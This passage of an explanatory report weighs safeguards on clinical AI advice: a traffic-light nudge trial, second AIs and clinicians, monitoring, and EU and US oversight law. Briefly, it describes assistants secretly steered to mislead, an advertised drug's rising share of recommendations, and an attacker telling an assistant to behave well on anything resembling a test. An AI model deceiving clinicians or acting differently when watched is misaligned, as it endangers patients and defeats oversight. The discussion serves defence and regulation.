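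Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in, much as in the earlier trial. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is good evidence that the nudge improved the physicians' work when half of the advice was wrong. In the earlier trial, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points, so the nudge may have recovered about half of such a loss. The confidence interval runs from a tenth to nearly all of the loss, and the two trials used different models.

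The headline result doesn't settle whether physicians rejected more wrong advice without also rejecting more right advice, because it is an average over all six cases. With three cases of each kind, the two effects must add up to twice the average:

**effect with wrong advice + effect with right advice = 2 × 7.6 = 15.2 points**

Very different results would fit this equation. The last column of the table shows what each would mean in a hospital where 95 per cent of the advice is right.

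| Effect with right advice (assumed) | Effect with wrong advice (implied) | Net effect if 95% of advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| +3 points | +12.2 points | +3.5 points |
| None | +15.2 points | +0.8 points |
| −3 points | +18.2 points | −1.9 points |

The nudge might have helped with both right and wrong advice, because a green light can encourage a hesitant doctor to accept a good suggestion. But if it lowered scores with right advice by even one point, the harm would slightly outweigh the benefit in this hypothetical hospital. Separate results for right and wrong advice therefore matter more than the average.

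The traffic light may also work less well on a model's natural mistakes. The researchers planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it hadn't made, and there was no particular reason to expect the other two models to share them. When GPT-5.1 makes its own mistake, it may be just as confident when it rates the answer afterwards. Models from other companies may have learned the same misconception from similar text, so the light could be green for a wrong answer.

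Physicians may also simply follow the light. That would improve decisions whenever the light is right, but it would replace reliance on one AI with reliance on three. Everyone in the nudge group saw both the light and the reminder about accuracy, so the trial can't show whether the reminder helped. If the light produced the entire effect, the trial is better evidence for having other models check the advice than for making doctors more critical.

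The direct costs are small, since the software only has to query three more models for each recommendation. But green requires complete confidence from all three models, so many sound recommendations might be orange, and doctors could learn over time to ignore a light that is nearly always orange.

### Checks after the decision

A colleague can catch a wrong decision before it affects the patient. This works best if the colleague looks at the case before hearing the AI's reasoning, because otherwise the same argument may persuade them both. The doctors in the London simulation asked for help in roughly the right cases, but the simulation included no senior doctor to provide it. A second opinion also takes a second doctor's time.

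A second AI is cheaper and could read the patient's record without seeing the first assistant's advice, then compare its own conclusion with the doctor's plan. If someone has secretly instructed the first assistant to mislead, a model from another company with separate instructions should be unaffected. But if someone has inserted a false statement into the record, both models will read it and may reach the wrong conclusion. A second AI may also miss omissions, as the automated checkers of clinical notes often did.

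Hospitals can also monitor the AI itself. They can compare its advice with later diagnoses, separately for each group of patients, or regularly give it test cases with known answers and see whether its advice has changed. This can reveal patterns that no single doctor would see, such as the rise in an advertised drug's share of recommendations from 35 to 48 per cent. A hospital that knew the usual share would need a little over 100 recommendations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a rise.

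Monitoring is slow, however, so some patients will have received bad advice before the pattern emerges. Monitoring would probably also miss an attacker who targeted a single patient, or who instructed the assistant to behave well on anything that looked like a test.

| Safeguard against manipulation | What it could reveal | Tested with clinicians? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | A scan altered after signing | Not in the forgery experiments |
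| Watermark | An image from a cooperating generator | Not in the forgery experiments |
| Second AI | Advice that other models doubt | Yes, in the nudge trial, but with planted errors and no steering |
| Second clinician | A plan that looks wrong to a colleague | Only requests for help, in the London simulation |
| Monitoring | Patterns across many patients | Not in the steering or advertising experiments |

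The steering experiment tested none of these safeguards. A natural next step would be to repeat it with a second AI that checks each decision. The nudge trial gives some reason for optimism, but its physicians read fixed recommendations, whereas a hostile assistant in a conversation could try to explain away a red light.

### What the law expects of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

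These duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because the technical standards and official guidelines weren't ready. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists medical devices among the products with the latest deadline. But according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), organisations that develop or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

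| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Supporting staff's AI literacy | Already in force |
| Human oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that prioritise emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 14 may never apply directly to most medical AI. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would move medical devices to another part of the Act, where the high-risk requirements don't apply. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, only a few articles apply to products in that part, and Article 14 isn't one of them.

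The proposal is still going through the European Parliament. On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's public health committee supported removing requirements that duplicate medical device law, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. It also wants the Commission to propose rules tailored to AI devices, and wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. Oversight duties could therefore return through medical device law.

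In the US, under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support software doesn't count as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. Under its guidance on these conditions, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also generally won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, provided that it meets the other conditions.

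### Whether the experiments support these expectations

Both legal systems give clinicians a chance to catch mistakes, but the experiments suggest this isn't enough. Participants in the chest X-ray experiment and the vignette pilot were free to reject wrong advice, yet they accepted about half of it or more. Fear of malpractice suits may also discourage clinicians from rejecting AI advice.

There is only weak evidence that awareness of automation bias protects people. Warnings had mixed results, and flawed advice still misled doctors who had been trained in AI. Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need.

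The American condition assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so and will recognise a bad one. Eye-tracking results from the London simulation give some reason to doubt this, because unsafe advice didn't measurably lead doctors to recheck the patient's chart. Written explanations did help primary care physicians resist wrong advice about skin cancer, so the assumption may hold for some tasks and kinds of explanation.

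Human oversight seems to work against glaring errors, such as the extreme doses in the London simulation. A law that guarantees clinicians' power to stop the AI therefore protects patients from such errors, but much less from plausible mistakes.

Oversight also becomes harder as AI improves. If p is the share of advice that is right, overruling the AI raises accuracy only when

**rejection rate for wrong advice ÷ rejection rate for right advice > p ÷ (1 − p)**

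This assumes yes-or-no decisions in which rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer. The required ratio is 5.7 for the AI in the earlier example, which was 85 per cent accurate, and rises to 19 at 95 per cent accuracy and 99 at 99 per cent. Clinicians achieved a ratio of about 3 in both the vignette pilot and the London simulation.

A low ratio can still be acceptable when the errors differ greatly in severity. Stopping a safe dose may delay treatment by a few minutes while a colleague checks it, but letting a tenfold overdose through may kill the patient. Before a product goes on sale, regulators could ask developers to measure both rejection rates by giving the intended users a mixture of right and wrong advice. Regulators could then judge whether the errors clinicians catch are serious enough to justify the good advice they reject.
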